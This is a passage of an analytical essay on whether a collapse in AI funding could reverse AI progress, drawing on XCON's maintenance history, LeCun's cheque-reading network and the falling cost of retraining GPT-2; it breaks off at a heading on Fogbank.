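# Whether AI progress can be reversed when funding falls: how far trained models and known methods persist

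## The argument that AI progress cannot be reversed

Many people who write about artificial intelligence argue that a collapse in investment could slow its progress but not undo it, mainly because anyone who holds a trained model can copy it exactly and a method stays known once somebody has found it. Bloggers, academics and company executives made this case in 2025, when talk of an AI bubble was already common, and again in 2026, when the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in a single week, as Mint reported in *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). In effect, they argue that the field cannot have another "AI winter", as researchers call its earlier funding collapses, or at least that another winter could not take away what AI systems can already do.

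### Models, training and inference

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations to produce a likely next fragment of text, called a token. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and an exact copy of those files is the same model.

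Training is the computation that produces the weights. In outline, the computer makes a prediction, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text and later over practice tasks. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips can divide the work within one step, but every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step begins, so tens of thousands of them must work as one system. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

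Inference, which means running the finished model to get an answer, takes computing power every time because the hardware must read the weights again for each token, as Stratechery notes. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors and could run it on about eight. Smaller models need even less hardware. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, runs on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

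A developer therefore pays for training before the finished model exists. Afterwards the model needs storage, plus chips and electricity whenever somebody uses it, but no further spending on training. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes an extreme example, a small language model whose training stopped on 29 June 2026 at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000. The virtual machine and then the whole cloud account behind it disappeared. The researchers still had a checkpoint, a file of the weights as they stood at that step, and they went on running and testing it and started later rounds of training from it. Stopping early left the saved model intact, but the run never reached the end of its schedule, where the adjustments to the weights would have become ever smaller. The researchers infer that the model is therefore worse than the completed one would have been.

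Whether a trained model remains available depends largely on who holds its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the maker of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. When the software company Citrix surveyed the field for *How to build an AI strategy that survives the bubble pop* (2026), people could download GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, but could use Kimi K3, from its rival Moonshot, only as a service because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Grogan argues, in a paper quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), that a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or on its "financial continuity".

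### Four claims

Most statements of the argument run several steps together. There are four of them:

1. Trained models persist. The weights are files, and files can outlive the company that made them.
2. Methods persist. Papers, code and what engineers know do not vanish when share prices fall.
3. Existing models hold unused capability. Better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on chosen examples) or more inference can improve results without a new model.
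4. Therefore a fall in funding slows progress but cannot reverse it.

All four appear in Fenollosa's (2025) short blog post *The end of the winters*, which listed Qwen, Mistral, Deepseek, Gemini and ChatGPT and said "they won't vanish". He wrote that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's models already work and could keep delivering value for decades without improving. If capital dried up, he expected researchers to optimise what they had, build smaller models with the same power and try more efficient designs. He called this an "AI autumn" and thought a winter like the earlier ones was "pretty much impossible".

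In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, software engineer Stephen Diehl hopes for a crash and compares it with the dot-com collapse of 2000, which left fibre-optic lines and data centres for sale at low prices. He expects server farms to outlast an AI crash in the same way, and says that published research, open-source models and programming tools "would all still be there". *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* gives a more guarded version of the argument. It warns researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to prepare for lost funding and status. But it predicts that "much of generative AI will remain" and that people will continue the important research, perhaps under other names.

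People outside the field usually make the argument by analogy. Christopher Tucci, who teaches digital strategy at Imperial College Business School, told Fast Company that the internet bubble ruined many firms and investors, but the internet itself only became more important. Ruchir Sharma, in a *Foreign Affairs* article cited in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), expected the damage to be "severe but not permanent".

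Several of those who make this argument earn their living from AI. Stout (2025) wrote in *The AI bubble will pop. Intelligence won't* that "AI isn't going back in the box". He is founder and chief executive of webAI, which sells AI that runs on customers' own machines, and he expects small systems of that sort to outlast the giant models. Stringham, who wrote *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), helps mid-sized companies put AI to use. Citrix was advising businesses that it would like to keep as customers. These interests don't make them wrong, and people with no such stake agree that the models will persist. Diehl calls the boom a speculative gold rush. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls the AI companies scams, but in Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025) he lists open-source models, cheap chips and skilled people among the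 things a crash would leave behind. That part of the argument is probably sound, since both the industry's critics and its salesmen expect the model files to survive.

### Unused capability

The third claim has narrower support, mostly from companies that sell AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just written of a "model overhang" in much the same sense (Storyboard18, *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026*). Fidji Simo, who heads products at OpenAI, added that models can do far more than most people experience day to day, a message that The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treated as the industry's story for the year. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in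 Willison (2026), suspected that talk of such a gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked clear product-market fit.

Evans's doubt applies to one half of the idea. A gap between ability and value can mean that a model would do a job well today if asked, or that it would do better with tools and instructions that do not exist yet. It can also mean that the model is less useful than its test results suggest, in which case there is little further value to gain from it. Adoption figures alone do not show which explanation is correct. Finding out requires an experiment that keeps the weights fixed and changes only the model's tools and instructions.

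Even where the unused capability is real, using it costs money. According to OpenAI, a typical power user of ChatGPT consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user. For ordinary users to catch up with power users, someone would have to pay for much more inference, which is a problem for an argument about what happens when funding runs out.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a bolder related claim in 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*. Douglas said that even if progress in algorithms stalled, the current ones would be enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Bricken expected this within five years, even if people had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Their claim is about training methods rather than finished models. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed the point, Douglas described collecting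 records of office work on a huge scale (he imagined training on "every screen in America") and then training models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a score steers the changes to its weights. Douglas and Bricken thought companies would pay for this because white-collar salaries are so large compared with the cost. Their claim therefore covers a stall in research while funding continues, and it offers much less reassurance about a fall in funding. Anthropic sells AI models, and Douglas and Patel are also among the investors in Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments for automating jobs, according to the company announcement that Zvi reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*.

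### Why the conclusion does not follow

"Reversed" can mean that a capability no longer exists, that people can no longer use it, or that the best available capability has begun to fall. The argument's first two claims settle the question only for the first meaning.

The AI capability that people can use may fall even if no trained model is lost. As long as somebody keeps a copy of every model, the set of surviving models cannot shrink, and the highest score among them on a fixed list of tasks cannot fall. But people can use only the models they can get access to and afford to run, and that smaller set can shrink while the full set grows. The tasks people have also change over time, and existing models may do worse on the new ones.

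A trained model can survive but become unavailable to the public, for example if its owner withdraws it. Gemini and ChatGPT, two of the five names on Fenollosa's list, are closed services. Google and OpenAI could switch them off and keep the weights, and nobody outside the companies could then use the models.

Another objection is that the largest models are expensive to run. Doctorow argued in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023) that a buyer who picked up a bankrupt company's model and servers for "pennies on the dollar" would still face the running costs. By 2025 he said he would not be surprised if none of the giant models stayed online after a crash. He accepts that models and skills persist, but he expects people to lose access to the most capable systems. His reasoning relies on the claim that AI chips last two to three years in practice, although their owners write them off over five.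 If he is right, the analogy with the internet weakens. Doctorow sends his own posts over fibre that the bankrupt WorldCom left in the ground, and model weights can persist as that fibre did, but the chips needed to run them would wear out within about three years.

The third way is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. The weights contain nothing about laws, prices, software versions or events from after training ends. Users can paste in newer documents or connect a search tool, which helps a good deal, but someone has to maintain those sources. Fenollosa's estimate of "decades" does not account for this.

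People who know how to train a model can train another only if they have the chips, data and staff, which a funding collapse removes, so the persistence of methods does not make progress irreversible either. Some of the knowledge also comes from practice. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better for a laboratory that did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and that progress itself brings in revenue, investment and talent. In a bust, laboratories would have less recent experience, and slower progress would bring in less money and talent, which would slow progress further.

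The argument holds if someone independent of the maker has a copy of the model, running it costs less than it is worth, and someone keeps it current. These conditions, which the argument leaves out, were clearly met for some abilities in 2026. Citrix placed the best open-weight models of July somewhere between Sonnet and Opus, the middle and upper tiers of Anthropic's range at the time, and concluded that a business could still do after a crash whatever it had done with Sonnet. That inference is reasonable, but by the same estimate, a business that relied on Opus, or on the stronger model Fable, could lose some of the abilities it used.

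A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* gives a different reason to expect progress to continue. Some companies, such as Google, could survive a crash in decent shape, hire researchers from failed rivals, buy their half-built data centres and keep training models. This may well happen, but the argument depends on funding continuing somewhere rather than on model files lasting.

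### "Overhang" in the debate on pausing AI

In arguments over whether governments should halt AI development, "overhang" means something else. AI Impacts uses the word for how much leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computation in training. In this sense, the capability does not exist yet, but the chips or ideas that could produce it are sitting unused.

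*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, describes a hypothetical in which a government bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more computation than before, and capability leaps ahead. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that if each of three chip generations during a three-year pause were four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation at the end. The size of the leap is disputed. Laboratories might catch up with where they would have been, or they might just resume at the old pace, and AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. It looked for a comparable leap in other technologies and found none.

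This kind of overhang applies poorly to a funding collapse, because it requires chips to keep improving while training stands still, and a crash would hurt chip makers too. AI Impacts itself says the worry does not apply where the cost of computation rises. A crash might instead put cheap second-hand chips on the market, as Diehl and Doctorow expect, but someone would still need the money to do a large training run on them.

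### Four tests for a particular system

Whether an AI system has survived the loss of its funding depends on four things that can be checked separately. The first is whether a copy exists. This is usually easy to find out for an open-weight model, because people outside the developer have the files, but for a closed model outsiders have to rely on what the developer tells them.

The next question is whether someone can run the model, which requires permission, suitable hardware and a price that users will pay. The answer can depend on who wants to run it, since a government may be able to run a model that a small firm cannot afford.

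If no usable copy of a system remains, people would have to rebuild it from known methods. They would need the written method, any details it left out, the data, the machines and a sponsor. Rebuilding may be impossible even while other models still run. Fithian and his Berkeley colleague Wesley Holliday, with more than two dozen co-authors, proposed in October 2026 that chip makers switch to chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Today's models would stay in use throughout the ten-year pause they had in mind, but people could not replace a model if they lost it.

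Finally, a program may still run and give the same answers as it did on its first day but be out of date, because the machines, products or rules it was built to deal with have changed.

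## Two AI systems after the funding collapse of the late 1980s

The AI industry that collapsed around 1987 sold expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote that most of what made such a program interesting was the knowledge that experts had put into words and engineers had stored in a "knowledge base". They also warned of unrealistic expectations, which had been building since about 1982. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, that was when the popular press took up AI, Japan made it the focus of a national "fifth-generation" computer project, and American corporations became interested in building their own expert systems.

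The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. These were specialised computers for running Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used, and cheaper general-purpose workstations could now do the same work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI spending soon afterwards, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 well short of its aims. The software companies shrank or switched to other businesses. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a commentator's recollections of the business, describes how Inference earned little from its expert-system software and then moved unsuccessfully into general programming tools. Its rival Aion lasted longer, perhaps because it sold to companies with IBM mainframes.

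XCON, an expert system that checked and completed computer orders, was already in daily use when the collapse came in 1987. A neural network that read bank cheques arrived only in the 1990s, too late for the collapse to hurt it, but it went through its own lean period when most researchers gave up on neural networks. The two programs had very different fates, and funding for AI research had little to do with the difference.

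### A program made of rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that customers often ordered parts that would not work together, or left out parts they needed. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, which held up production. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls that many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that DEC's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980.

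XCON took a customer's order, added any missing components and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program as using a database of more than 3,300 facts, which covered about 420 components. Each component had about eight relevant properties, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support. The rules for fitting the components together were harder to collect, because nobody had written many of them down. McDermott got 480 of them from DEC's experts, and by April 1980 the whole program had 772 rules.

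Each rule consisted of some conditions and an action. One dealt with the massbus, a high-speed connection that could take up to eight disk drives and master tape drives. In plain words, it was:

- If the program is now distributing drives among massbuses,
- and a disk drive with one port has no massbus yet,
- and no disk drive with two ports is still waiting,
- and the program knows how many devices each massbus should have,
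- and some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more,
- and the program knows which cable would connect the new drive to the previous device,
- then assign the drive to that massbus.

The condition about two-port drives was there because those drives had to come before single-port ones on the massbus.

The program kept a description of the order and of everything it had fitted together so far. On each cycle, which took about 150 milliseconds, it looked for rules whose conditions all matched the description, picked one and carried out its action. The action changed the description, so different rules might match on the next cycle. When several rules matched, the program chose one written for a special case over a more general one. It did everything it could within one subtask, such as filling a cabinet, before leaving it.

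XCON seldom had to try alternatives, because the first matching rule usually led to an acceptable next step. Packing circuit boards into boxes was an exception. XCON first tried to place the boards in the ideal sequence, then in a slightly worse one, then in any sequence that saved space. If all three attempts failed, it added another box to the customer's order and started again.

Many rules depended on small details of the hardware. For example, a box had room for five small backplanes, the panels that circuit boards plug into, and one large backplane could usually replace two small ones. It could not replace the second and third, because one power regulator supplied the first two small backplanes and another supplied the rest, and all the boards in a backplane had to draw power from the same regulator. If DEC had redesigned the power supply, this rule could have become wrong even though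 the program had not changed.

### Thousands of rule changes a year

According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Over six or seven years, 80,000 orders is about 12,000 a year, so the claimed saving is roughly $2,000 an order, or less if most of the orders came late. That is believable for computers with six-figure prices, but the estimate is secondhand, and it isn't clear whether anyone subtracted the cost of keeping XCON up to date.

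Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that one which nobody updates "will quickly become obsolete". After Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON in 1980, DEC gave the job of maintaining it to a group made up mostly of engineers who were not experts in AI. None of the group knew OPS-4, the programming language that McDermott had used, and they needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a training programme lasting about a year, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to supply people who could support its expert systems.

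XCON had about 1,000 rules when the DEC group took over, and 2,500 by the time Polit's article appeared in the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200, about half of which changed every year. DEC's staff were therefore changing around 3,100 rules a year, roughly four times as many as the whole program had contained in April 1980.

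In 1980 McDermott wrote that one of the project's main lessons was that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy". Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but reported that the program was becoming harder and harder to change. Both statements may have been true at the time. One person could know most of the program when it had 772 rules. By the time it had 6,200, a maintainer who added a rule for a special case also had to know which older rules it would override, because the program gave priority to special cases and could override the older rules without any error message. Even with a successful program, a trained staff and funding, DEC decided after seven years that it had to rewrite XCON. It developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing the successor in it.

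An old copy of XCON would therefore have lost its value quickly, though not all at once. It would still have given correct answers for orders that contained only old parts. But a typical VAX system had about 90 components, and the program had to get all of them right. Suppose that 1 per cent of the components on an average order were new since the copy was made. If new parts turned up independently of one another, about 40 per cent of orders (0.99^90) would contain none of them, and the other 60 per cent would include at least one part missing from the old copy's database. Real orders contained many copies of the same part, so the true share of affected orders would be lower, but a small change in the products could still spoil a large share of the answers.

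The old copy of the program would have failed obviously on new parts, because they were missing from its database. A change in how old parts fitted together was more dangerous, because the program would have kept drawing diagrams and some of them would have been wrong.

### How XCON ended

XCON survived the collapse of the AI market. DEC, a computer manufacturer, used it to fill its own orders and could pay the maintainers from computer sales. The company did well for several years after 1987, and in 1991 it had revenues of $14 billion and 121,000 employees. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) reviews a decade of building what had become a group of configuration systems, so DEC was still developing the idea two years after the Lisp machine market had disappeared.

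DEC's decline came later. Ken Olsen, who had led the company since its founding in 1957, resigned suddenly in 1992, and Compaq bought what remained of it in 1998. It is uncertain when XCON handled its last order. But its rules were about DEC's machines, so even well-maintained rules were bound to lose their value as customers stopped ordering those machines.

The method outlasted the program. By 1993 engineers at other companies were building their own configurators, which kept all the knowledge about a product in one central place, and they regarded XCON as the earliest and best-known example. Anyone who wanted to build one could read McDermott's reports, which explain the approach in detail. But knowing the method would not have helped someone configure a VAX with the latest disk drives. That required current rules, which existed only because DEC paid people to write them.

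In XCON's case, the claim that "methods persist" has a narrower meaning than usual. DEC could know how to build a configurator without having one that worked, and only the working program needed constant funding. If DEC had dismissed its maintainers in 1987 to save money, it would have kept every file but still lost much of the capability, probably within a year or two.

### Reading cheques

Banks in the 1990s employed many clerks to read cheques and type in the amounts. At AT&T Bell Labs, a group around Yann LeCun developed a system that could do part of this work, and NCR, which AT&T owned at the time, sold it to banks.

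The core of the system was a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes a small grid of weights across an image and calculates at each position how well the patch underneath matches a simple pattern, such as a short stroke or a corner. Further layers combine these matches into larger shapes, and the last layer scores each possible character. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, it needs far fewer of them than a network with separate weights for each part of the image, and it can detect a stroke wherever it appears. The network learns its weights from training examples, as today's language models do, so nobody has to write a rule for what a 7 looks like.

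Reading one digit is much easier than reading a whole cheque. An early version of the network, from about 1990, got 1 per cent of handwritten digits wrong and rejected about 9 per cent as too uncertain to read. If a similar network had read each digit of a five-digit amount separately, and its results for each digit were independent, it would have accepted all five only about 62 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 1 per cent per digit, about one amount in twenty would have contained a mistake. The system would also have had to find the individual digits, which can touch or overlap in handwriting.

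The complete system therefore considered several ways of cutting the amount into characters. The network scored the pieces, and the software arranged the possible readings as paths through a graph and looked for the path with the best total score. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio explained that they had trained the network and these graph-based models together on whole documents, so that each part learned to reduce the errors in the final reading. The system could also reject a cheque when it was unsure, which mattered to the banks because having a clerk type in the amount, as before, cost much less than entering a wrong amount in a customer's account.

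*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) claimed "record accuracy" on business and personal cheques and said that the system was reading several million a day. At that rate, it read more cheques in a morning than the number of orders XCON had processed in its first six years. The accuracy claim comes from the people who built the system. The volume is easier to believe, because banks had no reason to keep using a reader that made expensive mistakes.

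### The lean years of neural networks

From the mid-1990s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, above all support vector machines, which were easier to train and had a firmer mathematical theory. A small community continued to work on neural networks, with little money or prestige.

The cheque reader stayed in use after the company that had produced it broke up. AT&T split into three companies in 1996, and NCR left with the cheque business. When the 1998 paper appeared, LeCun, Bottou and their co-author Patrick Haffner were working at AT&T's research laboratory, so banks were using a system whose inventors and seller now belonged to separate companies. LeCun later recalled that banks were still using it in the early 2000s, though bank records would be stronger evidence, and it is uncertain when the last bank replaced it.

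The methods returned to favour in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used a convolutional network to win ImageNet by a wide margin. In this contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The team's network shared its basic design and training method with LeCun's, but had roughly a thousand times as many weights as the best-known network in the 1998 paper. They trained it on more than a million photographs with two video-game graphics cards. They made improvements of their own but did not have to reinvent the convolutional network, which had been published more than twenty years earlier and which some of its developers were still working on.

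This is probably the best historical evidence that methods persist. The field lost interest for about fifteen years but kept nearly all its knowledge. The cheque reader still worked as well as it had before, but the method did not produce anything like the results of 2012 until much larger collections of images and much faster chips existed. Other people had paid for both, and gamers in particular had financed the graphics cards. AI buyers now account for most of the demand for advanced chips, so researchers in another lean period could not count on another industry to finance the hardware on the same scale.

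### Why the cheque reader needed less upkeep

The way people write digits changes little from year to year, and a bank cannot change the layout of its cheques much without confusing its customers and other banks. A network that could read the cheques of 1996 could therefore read nearly all the cheques of 2001. Some upkeep must still have been necessary, for example when a bank bought new scanners or the computers running the software wore out. It is unclear how much this upkeep cost NCR, so the comparison with XCON is based mainly on what the two systems had to do.

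The neural network outlasted the hand-written rules more because of the job it did than because of its technology. A neural network that had learned to configure VAX computers from the orders of 1984 would also have made errors as soon as DEC changed its disk drives. A program of hand-written rules for adding up a column of figures could run for fifty years without changes.

How people could update a system depended on its technology. To correct XCON, a trained person had to find out what had changed, write or alter the rules, and check them against thousands of others. To correct a neural network, engineers collect new examples labeled with the right answers and train it further. This may be cheaper where examples are plentiful. A product that has just gone on sale has no examples yet, so being able to write down a rule is an advantage.

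McDermott had made some updates easier by keeping the facts about components in a separate database. When DEC introduced a disk drive much like the old ones, someone could add an entry for it without changing the rules. But about half the rules still changed each year, because new products also altered how parts fitted together and which steps the program had to take.

### Whether two narrow programs say anything about general models

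XCON and the cheque reader each did one thing, while a modern language model can do thousands. XCON could not read a sentence, so someone had to translate the manual for a new disk drive into rules. A language model can often use a new manual as soon as a user pastes it into the prompt, with no change to its weights. XCON's figure of 50 per cent a year therefore should not be applied to today's language models.

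The objection gives less support to the claim that such models do not age at all. A general model does many separate jobs, some more like reading cheques and others more like configuring computers. Correcting the grammar of a letter will be much the same task in ten years, but advising on tax or writing code that calls another company's software depends on details that other people keep changing. An old model could therefore remain excellent at the first sort of work and become unreliable at the second, and a single test score for the whole model would not show the difference. Pasted-in documents can supply new facts, but XCON's history suggests that looking up facts is sometimes the easier part of the job.

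DEC paid the full cost of maintaining XCON and got all the benefit, whereas the developer of a general model can spread the cost of a new version over millions of customers. This makes upkeep cheaper for each customer, but if the developer goes out of business, they all stop getting new versions at once. The failure of a company like Inference, by contrast, affected only the firms that had bought its software.

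A more serious weakness is that both programs are famous because they worked. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. If this was right, most expert systems of the boom never became working tools, and XCON was unusual in having any capability to lose. The two histories show how a working system can last or go out of date, but we can't estimate from them what share of today's AI products would survive a crash.

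## Making again what was once made: GPT-2 and a nuclear weapons material

Convolutional networks came back after fifteen lean years partly because LeCun and a few others had never stopped working on them. A harder test of whether methods persist is to look at what it took to make something a second time. Two well-documented cases had opposite results. A model that scores as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, now costs roughly a thousandth of what the original did. But the US government struggled for years to resume production of Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads, even though it had plenty of money.

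### The price of another GPT-2

The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left before GPT-2 appeared, estimates that the company trained it for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each, about $43,000 in all (quoted in Willison 2026). He probably means 32 boards of four chips, because Google charged $8 an hour for a board. Using 32 single chips would have cost about $11,000. Both totals exclude salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

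OpenAI initially withheld the largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, which gave outsiders a reason to make their own. Two master's students at Brown University, both new to language modelling, did so within months. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues matched many of OpenAI's results and pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding a model works only if others find it hard to replicate. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* put the value of the cloud computing at about $50,000. The copy therefore took about as much computing as the original, but the students needed neither OpenAI's staff nor its earlier research budget.

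In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 with llm.c, a compact training program he had written. The run took 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $672, at $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. His next project, nanochat, is a small kit for training a chatbot from start to finish. When it was released in October 2025, about 12 hours on the same kind of machine produced a model slightly better than GPT-2, according to Willison's *nanochat* (2025). By the end of January 2026 Karpathy needed only three hours.

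Other people then competed to lower the time. GitLink, a code-hosting site with a copy of nanochat's documentation, lists a run of 2.02 hours on 4 March. Latent Space reported that AI agents working on their own made about 700 changes and cut this to 1.80 hours. The latest record, 1.65 hours on 14 March, has weaker support because its sources are RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, and *train your own chatgpt*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog.

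| Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 boards (probably) | 168 | about $43,000 |
| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100 chips | about 12 | about $290 |
| nanochat, 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | about $73 |
| nanochat, 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 2.02 | about $48 |
| nanochat, 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | about $40 |

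The October 2025 and 14 March costs assume the same $24 an hour as the other nanochat runs. From 2019 to 2024, the cost fell by a factor of 64, or about 2.3 times a year. Karpathy gives a factor of 2.5 a year for the seven years to January 2026, and the March record would raise it to 2.7.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

We could learn little about methods from this fall if most of it came from cheaper chips. For the years up to 2024, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to Karpathy's run needing fewer arithmetic operations. Karpathy used better-filtered text and, unlike OpenAI, avoided training on the same text many times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 mostly to software that keeps the chips busier. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so this remainder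 might be negligible or fairly large.

His hardware factor is probably too high because he takes the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At the precision Karpathy used, the chip reaches that speed only in a mode that skips zeros, and its ordinary peak is half that. With the lower figure, the hardware factor falls to about 5.5 and the leftover factor rises to about 4. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, cheaper hardware then accounts for about two-fifths of the fall to 2024 instead of just over half.

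The split since 2024 is simpler because all the runs used the same number of H100s. The hourly price fell by only a seventh, from $28 to $24, while the time fell from 24 hours to 1.65, so nearly all of the recent saving came from better methods and data. The number of operations has also fallen since GPT-2. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so GPT-2 would have needed about 9 × 10^20 if, as Karpathy believes, it was trained on 100 billion tokens. A more detailed copy of the nanochat leaderboard on Mintlify lists 4.33 × 10^19 for the January 2026 run, about a twentieth as many.

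Some of this progress is specific to the contest. Karpathy's 2024 run had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, whereas nanochat runs have to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. Training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours with a change of training text, but the CORE score also fell, from 0.2602 to 0.2571. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, so some of the time saved may have come from beating it by a smaller margin.

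A related contest for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, shows more clearly where the methods came from. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the 77 record-setting changes by origin with help from an AI coding tool. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. Most of the gain thus came from knowledge that was already public.

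The cost of making GPT-2 kept falling long after OpenAI had moved on to larger models, because thousands of people were working on similar problems. In a deep funding collapse, many of them would stop. The published techniques would stay available, and training GPT-2 again would probably still cost less than $100 as long as somebody was renting out H100s. But the cost would fall much more slowly, if at all.

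### Matching a score without matching the model

OpenAI's original weights are still better at some things than models trained since. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, trained his own models of the smallest GPT-2's type from scratch. He then gave his models and OpenAI's the same extra training in following instructions, and had another language model compare their answers. OpenAI's weights consistently did better. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained on more text than was efficient for a model of that size, but Thomas could not settle this because too little is known about the original run. Anyone who wants GPT-2's exact behaviour still needs OpenAI's weights.

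Another attempt from 2019 shows that judging a reproduction also takes skill. Connor Leahy, then a student, trained his model on one of Google's large TPU clusters for about a week. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the work and his struggles with Google's software. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and kept his code as close to its paper as he could. In an *Addendum*, he admitted that he had let training text leak into his test data and had used measures he did not understand. When OpenAI helped him check the model, they found that it was weaker than the original.

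The nanochat results do not show what outsiders could do from the papers alone. Karpathy has years of experience at OpenAI and Tesla, and the project's documentation thanks Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, for advice. Gokaslan and Cohen are better evidence because they were beginners, but they worked only months after OpenAI's announcement, when the necessary software was current and many people could answer questions about it.

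### How few people could retrain GPT-4

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so GPT-4 is a more useful example. In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation about making GPT-4.5, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how few of its staff could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's training, guessed five to ten. The original had taken hundreds of people. Paino added that OpenAI had already used what it learned from the GPT-4.5 project to train another model of GPT-4's standard with a much smaller team.

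This is weak evidence that the capability would survive a crash. Paino was answering off the cuff in a film that promoted his employer, and nobody has tested his number. More importantly, his five to ten people would have OpenAI's code, data and computing clusters, which other employees would keep running. If the same people were laid off, they would lose access to all of this.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, provides a better test because it had neither OpenAI's code nor its training recipe. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If that cost had fallen as fast as GPT-2's, by a factor of 2.5 a year from the end of GPT-4's training in 2022, a similar model would have cost about $12 million by late 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, beat the original GPT-4 on most common tests and cost $5.6 million by the company's own estimate. That estimate excludes earlier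 research and experiments, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Even so, DeepSeek matched GPT-4 at a small fraction of its cost.

### Fogbank

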